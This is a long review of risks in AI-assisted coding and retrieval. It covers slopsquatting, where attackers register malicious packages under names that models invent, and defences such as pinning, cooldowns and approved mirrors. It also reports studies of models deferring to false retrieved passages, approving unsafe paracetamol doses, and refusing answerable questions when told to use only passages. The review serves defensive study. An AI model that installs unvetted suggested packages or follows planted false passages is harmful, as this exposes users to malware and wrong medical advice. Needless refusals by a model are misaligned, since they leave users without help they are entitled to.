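Models sometimes recommend packages that do not exist. An attacker can ask a model thousands of coding questions, collect the invented names and register malicious packages under them. A programmer or agent who later gets the same suggestion and follows it will install the malware. Security researchers call this attack slopsquatting.

The usual baseline is a 2025 study by Spracklen and colleagues, who generated 576,000 code samples with 16 models. On average, 5.2% of the packages named in commercial models' output did not exist, compared with 21.7% for open models. In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) gave five newer models the same 39,969 prompts each, then checked the package names in their output against the live registries.

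| Model | Invented share of package mentions | Share of responses with an invented name |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.6% | 2.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.1% | 2.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.8% | 3.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.8% | 2.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.0% | 2.2% |

(GPT-5.4-mini's share of responses is low partly because it gave no usable code for almost a third of the prompts.)

None of these models beats the 3.6% of GPT-4 Turbo, the best model in the earlier study. DeepSeek, the open model in the group, is now level with the commercial ones. Stronger models have come out since, and Churilov did not test agents that can search a registry. An agent that tries to install a package under an invented name normally gets an error and can correct itself, so the danger arises when the installation succeeds.

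That case still seems to be rare. Of 2,282 names that did not exist when the models suggested them, 25 had been registered within about six months, and at least one of those packages contained malware. Researchers may have registered some of the others to protect people. A list of invented names was also accidentally public from April to November, which let Churilov test whether publicity attracts attackers. Names on the list were no more likely to be registered than other invented names, though the groups were too small to detect anything but a large effect.

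All five models invented the same 104 package names, so an attacker could use a single malicious package to reach users of several companies' models. Churilov estimates that a search on this scale costs about $1,160. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware before the registries removed it.

Checking that a package exists before installing it gives little protection. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) found that half of the names invented by small models running on a user's own computer already belonged to low-quality or lookalike packages on PyPI. Churilov counted a name as invented only if no package already had it, so the rates in the table leave out such mistakes. An agent should also check who publishes the package, how long it has existed and whether it appears in the project's official documentation.

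### Flaws in generated code and private copies

Rashidi's models hashed passwords safely by calling established libraries, so this result supports importing cryptography more than writing it. The models were less reliable when the prompt didn't mention a danger.

A login system has many security risks, so it should limit repeated password guesses, end old sessions and make password-reset links expire. A user who asks an assistant to "add user login" mentions none of these requirements, and a model may leave one out of its code even if it can list them all.

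Maintained software has such flaws too. *Off Guard* (Shriki, 2026) describes how researchers at Wiz used Claude Code to search LiteLLM's source and found that one part of it would open a valid session for anyone who presented a made-up access token. They confirmed the flaw on hundreds of public servers. Wiz examined LiteLLM because so many organisations use it. Outside researchers have little reason to examine the login code of one private project, and usually they can't see it.

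A private copy also doesn't receive the fixes that follow such a discovery. Tools that warn about vulnerable packages compare the package names and versions listed in a project with published security advisories. Once a model has copied or rewritten a function, the project no longer lists the package it came from, so these tools have nothing to compare.

Private code is safer in one respect, because a flaw in it usually exposes only one site, while the flaw in LiteLLM exposed hundreds. This advantage may be shrinking. If attackers can use a model to search a large codebase for flaws with little effort, single targets become practical to attack, at least when attackers can get the code.

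### Pinning, waiting, vendoring and approved lists

A project can reduce the risks of importing without writing everything itself.

Pinning means specifying an exact version, such as `litellm==1.82.6`, instead of letting the installer choose the newest. A project can also record the file's hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. The installer computes the hash of each file it downloads and rejects any that doesn't match. A lock file records the version and hash of every package in the project, including transitive dependencies. *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain* recommends the command `pip install --require-hashes -r requirements.txt`, which rejects any package without a recorded hash. PyPI warns that the popular command `pip freeze` records versions but not hashes.

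In March, pinning protected people who ran LiteLLM from its official container image, because the image specified exact versions of its dependencies. But a matching hash only proves that the file is the one the project recorded. If the project recorded the hash of a malicious release, the installer will fetch the malware every time. An agent that upgrades every package to fix an unrelated error also removes the protection, so changes to the lock file deserve a separate review.

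A waiting period, or cooldown, protects users during upgrades by making the installer ignore any release younger than a set age, often three or seven days. PyPI quarantined the malicious LiteLLM releases within three hours in both attacks, so even a one-day wait would have avoided them. *Package Manager Trends* (Nesbitt, 2026) lists npm, Yarn, Bundler and several other installers that added cooldowns between May and September 2026.

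If everyone waits to install new releases, fewer people will run into new malware and report it. But security researchers also scan new uploads to PyPI, and when the package telnyx was compromised in the same campaign as LiteLLM, reports from trusted researchers triggered an automatic quarantine. The LiteLLM malware had a bug that crashed a laptop. It is hard to know how long it would have gone undetected without that bug, and better-written malware might stay undetected for more than three days, which would defeat a three-day wait.

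Security fixes shouldn't have to wait, mainly because 71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure (Pogorelec, 2026). LiteLLM (2026) adds that attackers with AI agents can use a public fix to work out how to exploit the flaw before users upgrade. LiteLLM now gives some users early access to fixes for the most severe flaws through a private registry. Dependabot, a GitHub tool that proposes upgrades, waits three days before proposing an ordinary upgrade but proposes security updates immediately (GitHub, *Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown*, 2026).

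A waiting period for new releases works only if the installer supports the setting. *Unfinished Work in Package Security* (Nesbitt, 2026) describes a contributor to the programming tool Nx who installed a malicious package 77 minutes after its release. The project had set a seven-day wait, but the contributor's installer was too old to recognise the setting and ignored it. The stolen credentials contributed to a malicious release of Nx's editor extension a week later. The newest versions of npm and pnpm stop with an error on settings they don't recognise. With other installers, a team can test the wait by trying to install something released that day.

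Vendoring means keeping a reviewed copy of a package in the project's own repository. Someone downloads one version, compares it with the published source, reads it and stores it with a note of its name, version and origin. The project keeps the code even if the author deletes the package, as left-pad's author did. Eidhof, in *Integrating Dependencies into LLM-Assisted Projects*, describes a looser form, in which a programmer pastes in the files and changes them as needed, and warns: "You start owning the code the moment you integrate." From then on someone has to watch for security advisories and apply the fixes by hand. Vendoring is reasonable for a few hundred lines that rarely change, but few teams could properly review a large library, let alone every new release of it.

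An approved list restricts which packages anyone can install. A team can run a private mirror, a server with copies of the packages it has vetted, and set every installer to download only from there. This works well against invented package names, because an agent that asks for a package outside the list gets an error even if an attacker has registered the name. The team should approve particular versions, because approving LiteLLM by name alone would have let the October release through.

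A mirror of approved packages is safer for a coding agent than an instruction to use only those packages, because the agent may overlook the instruction. The team also has to block the agent's access to the public registries, or the agent can download from them instead. But if approval takes a week, the agent will probably write its own version of a package, and the project may end up with more unreviewed code than it would have had without an approved list. A short list of common packages, with a quick way to request others, would make this less likely.

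### A string helper and a password store

Suppose a website needs a function that turns the title "Ten Ways to Sleep" into `ten-ways-to-sleep` for use in a web address. The agent should first check whether the project or its installed libraries already have one. If not, it should write the function itself, in about ten lines. A person can read them in a minute, a few tests will cover the likely inputs, and the worst plausible mistake is an ugly address or two articles with the same address.

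Importing a package for this would save almost no work, and it would let the package's publisher run code on the team's machines. A malicious string package can steal the same credentials as a malicious cryptography package, because the installer and Python give both the same access. The cost formula uses a single loss $L$ for every undetected error, but here the loss from a bad import could be thousands of times the loss from a bad helper.

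A library is probably worth importing if the task turns out to be larger than it looked. Converting Chinese or Arabic titles into Latin letters, for example, takes large tables and knowledge of the languages. A function that removes dangerous code from user-submitted text also looks simple, since it takes a string and returns a string, but attackers will look for inputs that its author didn't think of.

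An assistant should use a maintained library for password storage. The code may be no longer than a string helper, but a mistake in it could expose every user's password if the password database is stolen, and ordinary login tests would not reveal the mistake.

A compromised password library would be worse than a compromised string package because it would receive every password unhashed. The team should therefore choose an established release that is at least several days old, pin it and its dependencies by hash, and install security fixes without waiting. The agent then writes only the few lines that call the library. To avoid adding a package, a Python project can use scrypt, a suitable hash function in the standard library, but the agent then has to generate the salt, choose the settings and compare the hashes safely, which argon2-cffi would otherwise do.

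## How a model weighs a retrieved text against its own knowledge

A language model that retrieves a text may follow it, ignore it, or mix it with what the model learned in training, whereas a program that imports argon2-cffi runs the library's code as written. Whether retrieval helps depends on what the text says and what the model would have answered without it.

| | The passage is right | The passage is wrong |
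|---|---|---|
| The model alone is right | Nothing to gain, and the extra text may distract the model | Following the passage spoils a right answer |
| The model alone is wrong | Following the passage corrects the answer | Neither has the answer, so the model should decline or search again |

Over-deference does its damage in the top right cell, and under-deference in the bottom left.

### Gains on unknown questions, losses on known ones

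Suppose a model can answer a share $k$ of questions without retrieval. Adding passages can only raise its score on the other questions and only lower its score on these, so

$$\text{net effect}=(1-k)\times\text{gain on unknown questions}-k\times\text{loss on known questions}$$

Pandey (2026), in *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?*, measured each part for several small models. The largest in the main experiment, a compressed version of Qwen2.5-7B, knew 18.5% of the answers. With passages from an ordinary search, it answered 8.0% of the questions it had previously got wrong, but it lost 51.2% of those it had got right:

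$$0.815\times 8.0-0.185\times 51.2\approx -3.0\text{ percentage points}$$

Pandey then guaranteed that the top passage contained the answer. Of the questions the model missed without retrieval, the share it got right with retrieval rose to 14.6%. Of those it answered correctly without retrieval, the share it got wrong with retrieval fell to 41.6%. The net improvement was 4.2 points. At those rates, retrieval would hurt a model that already knew more than about 26% of the answers, even with the answer in the top passage.

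These figures are for small models, and they probably make retrieval look worse than it is. The search covered about 2% of Wikipedia and found a passage containing the answer for only 16% of the questions. A "perfect" passage contained the words of the answer but didn't necessarily answer the question. Pandey also required an exact match, so a right answer in different words counted as wrong. Looser scoring would raise the 14.6% to about 21%. The wording of answers can affect scores considerably. In *Retrieval-Constrained Decoding Reveals Underestimated Parametric Knowledge in Language Models*, El Hamdani, Haffoudhi and colleagues (2025) raised Llama-3.1-70B's score on their factual questions from 32.3% to 46.0% by restricting its output to standard names.

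### Tests on stronger models

Stronger models seem to make much better use of evidence. *CUE-R* (2026) tested GPT-5.2 on 100 questions from HotpotQA, one of Pandey's two sources. The model answered 69% correctly with the original evidence, 48% after the experimenters removed evidence, and 49% after they replaced it. Replacing evidence did no more harm than removing it, and both lowered accuracy by about 20 points.

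Perfect retrieval doesn't guarantee success on harder tasks. In *τ-Knowledge* (2026), a test of conversational agents, Claude Opus 4.5 completed 24.7% of tasks when it searched the files itself and 39.7% when the right documents were already in its input. Better search could therefore add up to 15 percentage points, but the model failed most tasks even when given the right documents.

The net effect of retrieval also depends on how much the model already knows. *From Crawled to Published* (2025) reports that a model without documents answered 67% of a set of HotpotQA questions but almost none from BrowseComp-Plus, whose questions require research. Retrieval can therefore turn many more correct answers into wrong ones on the HotpotQA questions than on BrowseComp-Plus.

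Sometimes the instructions cause the loss in accuracy. *In RAG We Trust?* (2026) tested a model that scored about six points higher with no passages than with ordinary retrieved ones, because it was instructed to answer only from the passages. Without passages, it correctly named Colin Kaepernick's football team, but when the search didn't find the answer, it replied that it didn't have enough information. Given three true but irrelevant passages, it declined to answer in all 147 cases. The designer could have allowed it to use its own knowledge when the passages didn't contain the answer.

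Unhelpful text can also distract a model. In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) added such text to 11 tests. Gemini 2.5 Pro's average score fell from 77.8 to 70.8 with a random document, and to 48.0 with text that another model had written to resemble useful material. Its score fell from 87.3 to 37.4 on one set of multi-step questions, but only from 87.7 to 83.2 on a set of competition mathematics problems. Tools improved models' results when the input was clean but worsened them when it was noisy, because errors carried over from one step to the next.

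Removing only some of the misleading passages may not help much. *The First Drop of Ink* (2026) mixed easy and hard distractors in different proportions and found that much of the loss in performance came from the first 10% of hard ones. A long list of search results is therefore riskier for question answering than for a Lean prover, because no checker rejects an answer based on the wrong paragraph.

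### Training on a text or keeping it in a store

A developer can put a text into the model's training data, into a searchable store, or into both. Singh, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *To Memorize or to Retrieve*, trained models with between 30 million and 3 billion parameters, or weights, on up to 100 billion tokens of web text. They then gave each model five passages per question from stores of up to 20 billion tokens. Some stores held new text, and others held text from the model's own training data. They fitted this formula separately to each of nine benchmarks:

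$$L=P-\frac{C\,\log(1+\eta r)}{n^{\delta}\,(t/10)^{\zeta}}$$

$L$ is the loss, which measures how improbable the right answer is under the model, so lower is better. $n$ is the number of parameters in billions, $t$ the number of training tokens per parameter, and $r$ the size of the store in billions of tokens. $P$ is the loss without retrieval, which falls as the model or its training data grows. The term after the minus sign is the benefit of retrieval, and $C$, $\delta$, $\zeta$ and $\eta$ are fitted constants.

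For Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, $\delta$ is 0.604 and $\zeta$ is 0.258. A model three times as large, with the same amount of training per parameter, therefore gets about half the benefit ($3^{-0.604}\approx 0.52$). Ten times as much training per parameter also cuts the benefit by almost half. Because of the logarithm, each doubling of a large store adds about the same small amount. A store with one token per parameter, or 3 billion tokens for the largest model, typically gave 91% of the largest observed gain, so larger stores added little.

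Text in a retrieval store can also substitute for training text. The store was a poor substitute when the model had been trained on fewer than roughly five tokens per parameter. Above that ratio, one stored token could improve performance as much as several training tokens, although the total improvement still available was sometimes small.

Large models can still benefit from retrieval. When Singh and colleagues measured accuracy on multiple-choice questions instead, the larger and better-trained models usually gained more. A passage can raise the probability a small model gives to the right answer and still leave a wrong answer more probable. The experiment also tested only models of up to 3 billion parameters and used general web text. A few hundred clinical guidelines would be a tiny store by this measure, but they could be very useful to someone whose question they answer.

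For the models with at least 728 million parameters, retrieving from text they had already trained on gave 72–92% of the benefit of retrieving from new text. So a guideline can be worth retrieving even if the model saw it in training.

### Whether the passage holds enough to answer

A search engine can return a passage on the right subject that doesn't answer the question. In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) call a passage sufficient if there is some plausible answer to the question given the information in it. If the question is which country Ali lives in, "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient, because there is also a Paris in Texas. The passage becomes sufficient if it adds that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille at the weekend.

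A system can test whether a retrieved passage is sufficient to answer a question before the model replies, because the test doesn't require knowing the right answer. Gemini 1.5 Pro judged sufficiency correctly in 93% of 115 examples that people had labelled. But a sufficient passage can still be false or unsuitable for a particular case. For example, the NHS tablet counts are enough to answer a question about the adult dose of paracetamol, but they may be wrong for an adult who weighs 45 kg.

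Models of that period often answered when they should have declined. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84% of questions without retrieved text but only 52% with it. Some of that change was justified because retrieval had supplied answers, but the models also gave many wrong answers when the text was insufficient. Declining whenever the text is insufficient would be too strict, because models still answered 35–62% of those questions correctly. Some of those answers came from the models' own knowledge, and in other cases the passage supplied one missing fact. Joren and colleagues combined the sufficiency rating with the model's own confidence, which raised the share of correct answers among those given by 2–10%.

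A passage that almost answers the question can cause more errors than one that doesn't mention the subject. In *CLADE* (2026), Qwen2.5-7B answered questions about which conditions drugs treat. It was wrong on 26.0% of questions when the page gave only the broader family of the answer, and on 2.2% when the page didn't mention the subject. Part of the gap comes from the questions, because the models also made more mistakes on the first group when they were given no page.

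Telling a model to decline to answer helps in only some of these cases. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) tested small models with five passages at a time. In the misleading condition, one passage contained a plausible wrong answer and the other four had no answer. Instructions to decline worked when evidence was missing but not when it was misleading, and *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) reports a similar result. A false answer is harder for a model to detect than a missing one because it looks much like a true answer.

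Contradictions between passages should be easier to detect. In *LIT-RAGBench* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4 detected the contradiction and declined to answer in every task that contained one, while many other models relied on one source without comparing it with the rest.

### When the passage contradicts the model

Researchers test when models follow a false passage by altering facts in real ones. *ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) did this for about 1,300 questions, including 249 about drug doses. One question was about the maximum daily dose of olanzapine, an antipsychotic, for agitation in adults. The reference answer was 30 mg, but GPT-4o answered 20 mg without a passage. It changed its answer to 30 mg when given the correct passage, and to 45 mg when given one with the dose raised by half. When the passage gave 300 mg, the model kept its answer of 20 mg.

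When the model's own answer was right and the passage was wrong, GPT-4o followed the passage 61% of the time and Claude Opus, the 2024 model, did so 31% of the time. When only the passage was right, each model followed it in about 90% of cases and kept its own wrong answer in about 4%. Deferring too much to the passage was therefore the more common failure, at least on questions of this kind.

The models were more likely to keep their own answer when they were confident in it. Wu and colleagues used the model's confidence to choose between its answers with and without the passage, after adjusting for its tendency to be more confident when it had a passage. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 61.5% to 75.4%, but it also kept its own wrong answers more often.

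Newer models still follow false statements, but how often they do so depends heavily on their instructions. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) put one false sentence before each of 450 factual questions, such as who directed a film. The table gives the share of answers that followed the false sentence. The last two rows come from a separate run with 100 of the questions.

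| What the model received | GPT-5.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| The false sentence and the question | 98.4% | 99.1% | 97.6% |
| The same, after it had already answered once | 84.0% | 85.1% | 96.0% |
| The same, for the best-known subjects only | 71.0% | 71.7% | 94.5% |
| An instruction to use only the document | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| An instruction to use its own knowledge, with a warning about errors | 6.1% | 7.6% | 11.8% |

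The first row may be less alarming than it looks, because someone who pastes in a sentence and asks about it may well want the answer that sentence gives. GPT-5.5 also had only 62% of the answers right to begin with, so it often had no correct answer to abandon. The last row shows that these models can disregard a document when there is a reason to.

Longer and more convincing passages are harder for a model to set aside. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) told GPT-5.2 to answer from its own knowledge. It kept its earlier answer 89.2% of the time when the passage agreed with it, 71.8% when the passage contradicted it implausibly, and 33.7% when the contradiction was plausible. The plausible passages came from data sets in which a question can have more than one acceptable answer, so the model's changed answers weren't always wrong, but they did go against the instruction. GPT-5.2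 also sometimes failed to follow the opposite instruction. When told to use only the passage, it scored about 31 points lower if the passage was implausible than if it agreed with the model's earlier answer.

Plausibility is a poor test for a vetted source because a source is most valuable when it corrects the model's own knowledge, which is also when it will seem least plausible to the model. GPT-4o rejected a tenfold error in the olanzapine dose but accepted a 50% overdose, which a reader is also less likely to notice. If a regulator cut a maximum dose to a tenth, the new guideline would look to the model like a decimal-point error.

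*Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that models are least likely to accept what a passage says about changing or disputed facts, and that whether a fact is changing or disputed predicts resistance better than its popularity does. Jeripity Venkata, by contrast, found that popularity mattered and the number of edits to a subject's database entry did not, but the questions were mostly about stable facts such as a film's director. If models do resist updates, under-deference will be worst for new drug advice and renamed library functions, where their training is most likely to be out of date.

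### Source names, dates and track records

A source label can affect which text a model favors, apart from how plausible each text is. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) showed 13 open models two tables that disagreed about an invented person, place or product. They measured how the probability of each answer changed when they attributed the tables to different sources. The models generally preferred government agencies to newspapers, and newspapers to private individuals or social media users. The models also preferred newspapers with more readers and accounts with more followers. Academic titles had only a weak effect.

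Repeating a less trusted source's claim could reverse a model's preference for a more trusted one. This is a problem for retrieval because ten web pages may copy the same old forum answer while the current standard appears once. A system can reduce the effect by removing duplicates before passing the results to the model. Schuster and colleagues reduced it by up to 79.2% with extra training.

A model may be able to identify the more reliable source and still not choose its report. In *What Counts as Evidence?*, Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) gave models conflicting reports from two sources, one that had been right in seven of eight earlier reports and another that had been right in four of eight. They then swapped the sources' track records and counted how often the model's choice changed. If exactly one report is true and the sources err independently, the odds are 7 to 1 in favour of the source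 with the better record, so a model that always picks the likelier answer would change its choice after every swap.

| Model | Identified the better source | Effect of swapping the records | Effect of event date | Effect of order in the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100 points | 99.8 points | 0.2 points |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 88.3 points | 87.0 points | 1.0 point |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73.0 points | 58.0 points | 5.7 points |
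| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 points | 25.3 points | 2.3 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6.3 points | 68.2 points | 13.8 points |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0 points | 44.2 points | 8.2 points |

Every model in the table could identify the better source almost perfectly, but how much this affected their choices ranged from not at all to a complete reversal. The dates of the events affected all the models, to very different degrees. Some of the low scores reflect attention to other evidence. For instance, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 responded strongly to whether two reports came from separate observations or the same one.

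Asking a model to judge its sources may achieve little by itself. When *ConflictScore* (2026) had gpt-oss-20b assess how trustworthy its documents were before it rewrote its answers, its score on a truthfulness test rose from 85.03 to 85.19. An explicit rule seems to work better. Zhang and colleagues found that swapping the records changed Qwen3.5-27B's choices by 1 point at first, by 25.6 points after they restated the relevant facts, and by 64.4 points after they organised the facts and added a rule for weighing them. The smaller Qwen3.5-9B hardly responded to the records under any of these conditions.

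In another part of the same experiment, Zhang and colleagues added a record that was marked as trusted and directly settled the question. All six models in the table then gave the right answer at least 96% of the time. This is the most encouraging result for vetted sources, but the scenarios were invented, so the models had no knowledge of their own to weigh against the record.

The designer of an assistant usually knows which sources are vetted and can list them in the instructions, so the model doesn't have to infer them. The instructions for a drug-dose assistant might tell it to follow the current guideline where it covers the patient, to use other knowledge only where it doesn't and disclose this, and to report any conflict between the two. None of these experiments tested that exact rule, but it should prevent the needless refusals in *In RAG We Trust?*, and reporting conflicts gives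 the user a chance to catch an error in the guideline. The retrieval program itself should add the source's name and date, based on where it fetched the page, because anyone can write "NHS" at the top of a fake page.

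## Retrieval from medical, legal and technical texts

When an assistant answers from a clinical guideline, a court decision or a building code, no program like Lean's checker can reject a wrong answer. The assistant can fail to find the right text (a search failure), misunderstand the text it finds (a misreading), or find and understand a text that doesn't apply to the case (a misfit). A study that only counts wrong answers can't show whether an assistant needs a better search engine, a better model or more information from the user.

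### How a dose question can go wrong

When the 45 kg adult asks about paracetamol, the search may return the NHS tablet counts without the warning about low body weight. A search can also return a passage about the right drug that doesn't address its safe dose. *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (Kim, Sohn et al., 2025) describes a case in which GPT-4o called 400 mg the safest single dose of ibuprofen. The search had returned a study of how the body processes the drug, which used 400 mg but did not address safety, and GPT-4o misread it and cited it as support.

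A model can also misread a dose rule because the rule has several parts: the amount per dose, the gap between doses and the daily total. *Can I Take Another Dose?* (Kousar, Han and colleagues, 2026) quotes a real Reddit question about taking 2,000 mg of paracetamol twice a day. GPT-4o-mini approved this because the total stayed within the daily maximum of 4,000 mg, but each dose was twice the limit for a single dose.

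Even if the assistant finds the whole NHS page and reports it accurately, the advice may not suit the person, because their weight isn't on the page. Advice also varies by country. Tylenol Extra Strength, an American brand, has the same 500 mg of paracetamol per tablet, but its label allows six tablets in 24 hours instead of the NHS's eight, and requires six hours between doses instead of four.

Kousar and colleagues built a benchmark, DoseBench, from 230 questions about paracetamol and ibuprofen. The right answer is yes for 74 and no for 114. The other 42 lack a necessary fact or call for clinical judgment, so the model should answer that it can't tell. Eight models answered with and without a sheet of facts from the drug labels. The sheet included the relevant limits, so most of the errors that models still made with it were probably in applying those limits. The table gives the results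 for GPT-5.6 Terra, the newest model in the test.

| Added to the question | Right answers | Forbidden doses approved | "Can't tell" cases recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 54.8% | 14.9% | 78.6% |
| Label facts | 67.0% | 14.9% | 66.7% |
| A checklist | 42.6% | 5.3% | 95.2% |
| Both | 62.2% | 12.3% | 76.2% |

The sheet of label facts raised accuracy for all eight models, by a median of 3.7 points, but six of them got worse at recognising the "can't tell" cases. GPT-5.4-mini recognised 69% of these without the sheet and only 33% with it. The models may have taken the sheet as a sign that they had enough information to answer.

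The checklist reminded the model to consider the drug's strength, earlier doses, elapsed time and missing information. The checklist alone made some models so cautious that they rarely gave a useful answer. The checklist and label facts together raised accuracy and reduced false approvals for seven of the eight models. A dose assistant should probably have both, with body weight added to the checklist.

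### Medical answers with and without retrieval

The cleanest way to test retrieval is to ask the same model the same questions with and without it. Vollmer, Schorn and colleagues (2026) did this in *A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models*, using five models and 50 questions they wrote from a 156-page German guideline on mouth cancer. For the retrieval runs, a search added five passages from the guideline to the model's input. Claude Sonnet 5 judged each reply against the guideline's answer. With retrieval, the share of replies containing a false or invented claim fell from 42% to 4%, and accuracy rose by 0.64 points on a five-point scale.

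Three surgeons also graded the replies and found almost the same gain in accuracy. They were not supposed to know which replies had used the guideline, but they could tell 98.5% of the time, so their expectations may have influenced their grades. The 42% is also less certain than it looks, because in an earlier round the same surgeons found invented content in only 1.3% of the replies from one model, Mistral Small, whereas the judge later flagged 36% of that model's replies. Still, the judge found a large drop for every model, and the replies with retrieval were shorter, so the judge wasn't simply rewarding length.

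By contrast, Kim and colleagues found that retrieval can make medical answers worse. Eighteen medical experts graded the answers of GPT-4o and a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, to 200 questions from patients and medical exams. With retrieval, the share of GPT-4o's answers that were free of factual errors fell from 68% to 62%. Both models also left out slightly more of the necessary information.

The most likely reason for the disagreement is how well each search worked. Vollmer and colleagues wrote their questions from the only document in their collection, and the search placed the right passage in the top five 92% of the time. Kim and colleagues searched a mixed collection for answers to questions that other people had written. Only 22% of the top 16 passages were relevant, and for 31% of the questions none were. When someone asked whether poison ivy is contagious, the search returned passages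 about the comic-book villain Poison Ivy, and Llama used them in its answer. Searching a collection of clinical guidelines would at least have prevented this error.

Kim and colleagues also compared how many of the facts needed for a good answer GPT-4o included with and without retrieval. When the search found a supporting passage and the model cited it, the share of these facts in the answers rose from 63.7% without retrieval to 66.8% with it. When the search found a passage but the model didn't cite it, the share fell from 63.2% to 58.8%. When the search found no supporting passage, the share fell from 58.1% to 56.4%. So the model sometimes left out facts it would have included without retrieval, perhaps because it kept to the passages it had.

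Search can work very well on guidelines. In *Grounding Large Language Models in Clinical Evidence*, Lewis, Thio and colleagues (2025) indexed 300 guidelines from NICE, which issues national clinical guidance in England, as 10,195 passages. Their system placed the right passage in its top ten for 99.1% of 7,901 test questions. But a small model wrote each question from the passage that answered it, so the questions probably matched the passages' wording more closely than a busy doctor's would.

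Seven NHS clinicians then graded answers to 70 questions from two models that used the same search system. They scored GPT-4.1 at 98.7% for accuracy and marked an average of one of its answers as unsafe, compared with three for o4-mini. Models can therefore misread text even when the search is good, and some do so less than others. The clinicians did not grade answers written without retrieval, so their scores don't show how much the guidelines helped.

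### Whether stronger models benefit less

Early studies found large gains from retrieving guidelines. Lewis and colleagues cite one in which GPT-4's rate of correct answers about cancer care rose from 57% to 84% with retrieval, and another in which accuracy on hepatitis C rose from 43% to 99%. The gains look much smaller for recent models. Vollmer and colleagues found that retrieval raised accuracy by 0.94 points for Mistral Small but by only 0.30 for GPT-5, too little to rule out chance. GPT-5 gained less partly because it started closer to the top of the scale.

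Kim and colleagues tested this more widely, on 2,374 questions from five medical question sets and 1,278 published clinical cases. They also tested a version meant to improve the search, in which the model first reasons about the question, the system searches with that reasoning, and a filter trained on the experts' judgments removes irrelevant passages. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with the same model without retrieval.

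| Model | Question sets, ordinary search | Question sets, improved search | Clinical cases, ordinary search | Clinical cases, improved search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | +2.1 | +6.6 | −0.3 | +5.0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | +0.7 | +2.6 | −0.7 | +3.5 |
| GPT-4o | +0.2 | +0.5 | −2.2 | +2.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | −2.6 | −1.0 | −5.0 | −1.0 |

Kim and colleagues found that ordinary retrieval lowered accuracy on the question sets for six of the nine models they tested. The improved version helped all but the two strongest models. They suggest that a strong model already knows most of what is in common medical collections, so it has little to gain. The improved search can also fail when the model's first guess is wrong. In one case, the model suspected parvovirus, so the system searched for that and never found the evidence for the correct diagnosis, a tick-borne infection called ehrlichiosis.

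But the pattern has exceptions. In DoseBench, GPT-5.6 Terra gained 12 points from the label facts, the most of any model. It had often answered that it couldn't tell, even when the question contained enough information, and the label apparently led it to give definite answers more often. In the mouth cancer study, the share of GPT-5's replies with a false or invented claim fell from 28% to 4%, even though its accuracy score hardly changed. A reply can get the main recommendation right and still include an invented detail, such as the wrong strength of evidence.

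Public question sets mostly test settled knowledge. They rarely cover last month's guideline or a hospital's own protocol, which no model could have learned in training. Retrieval probably helps stronger models less on textbook questions, but there is much less reason to expect its benefit to shrink for questions about new or internal documents.

Retrieval doesn't always improve accuracy for weaker models either. The review *Generative large language models in the clinical management of Alzheimer’s disease* includes one retrieval system, which made answers easier to use but no more accurate.

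### Medical search products

Doctors mostly use finished products, such as OpenEvidence, which answers from the medical literature. Comparing these products with general chatbots can help a hospital choose between them, but they differ in much more than retrieval.

In *First, do NOHARM* (2025), Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues tested four retrieval products and 20 general models on 100 cases that family doctors and other generalists had sent to specialists, and on 1,000 variants of those cases. Specialists rated 4,249 possible actions for benefit and harm. The advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system, and the retrieval products had the lowest rates. Most severe errors were omissions, such as failing to order an important test. A prompt that asked for complete advice improved the general models and made the retrieval products worse, but the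 retrieval products still did better.

In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026), 149 physicians compared pairs of answers to 620 real questions from doctors, without knowing which system had written each answer. For accuracy, OpenEvidence's win rate was 25 percentage points higher than its loss rate. Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro won about as often as they lost, and GPT-5.5's win rate was 21 points lower than its loss rate. However, the questions came from OpenEvidence's users, and the company sent out the survey. On questions from another source, OpenEvidence's margin was smaller, at about 14 points.

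A third study, by Krithik Vishwanath and colleagues in *Nature Medicine*, found the opposite. It compared OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI with GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, according to TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments*. EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests* reports that Gemini scored 97.4% on US licensing exam questions, OpenEvidence 89.6% and UpToDate 88.4%. The gap was wider in open-ended medical conversations, where GPT scored 88.0% and OpenEvidence 62.6%. The general models also did better on physicians' real questions.

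In the journal's *Peer Review File* (2026), a reviewer objected that design flaws undermined the first draft's conclusions. Exam questions do seem a poor test of a lookup tool, since a strong model can answer them from memory. But Feng and colleagues' study is itself biased towards the kind of question OpenEvidence's users ask, so the dispute isn't settled. Simon Spichak, a correspondent for the medical publisher JMIR, says there are too few independent evaluations and too little data on whether patients do better.

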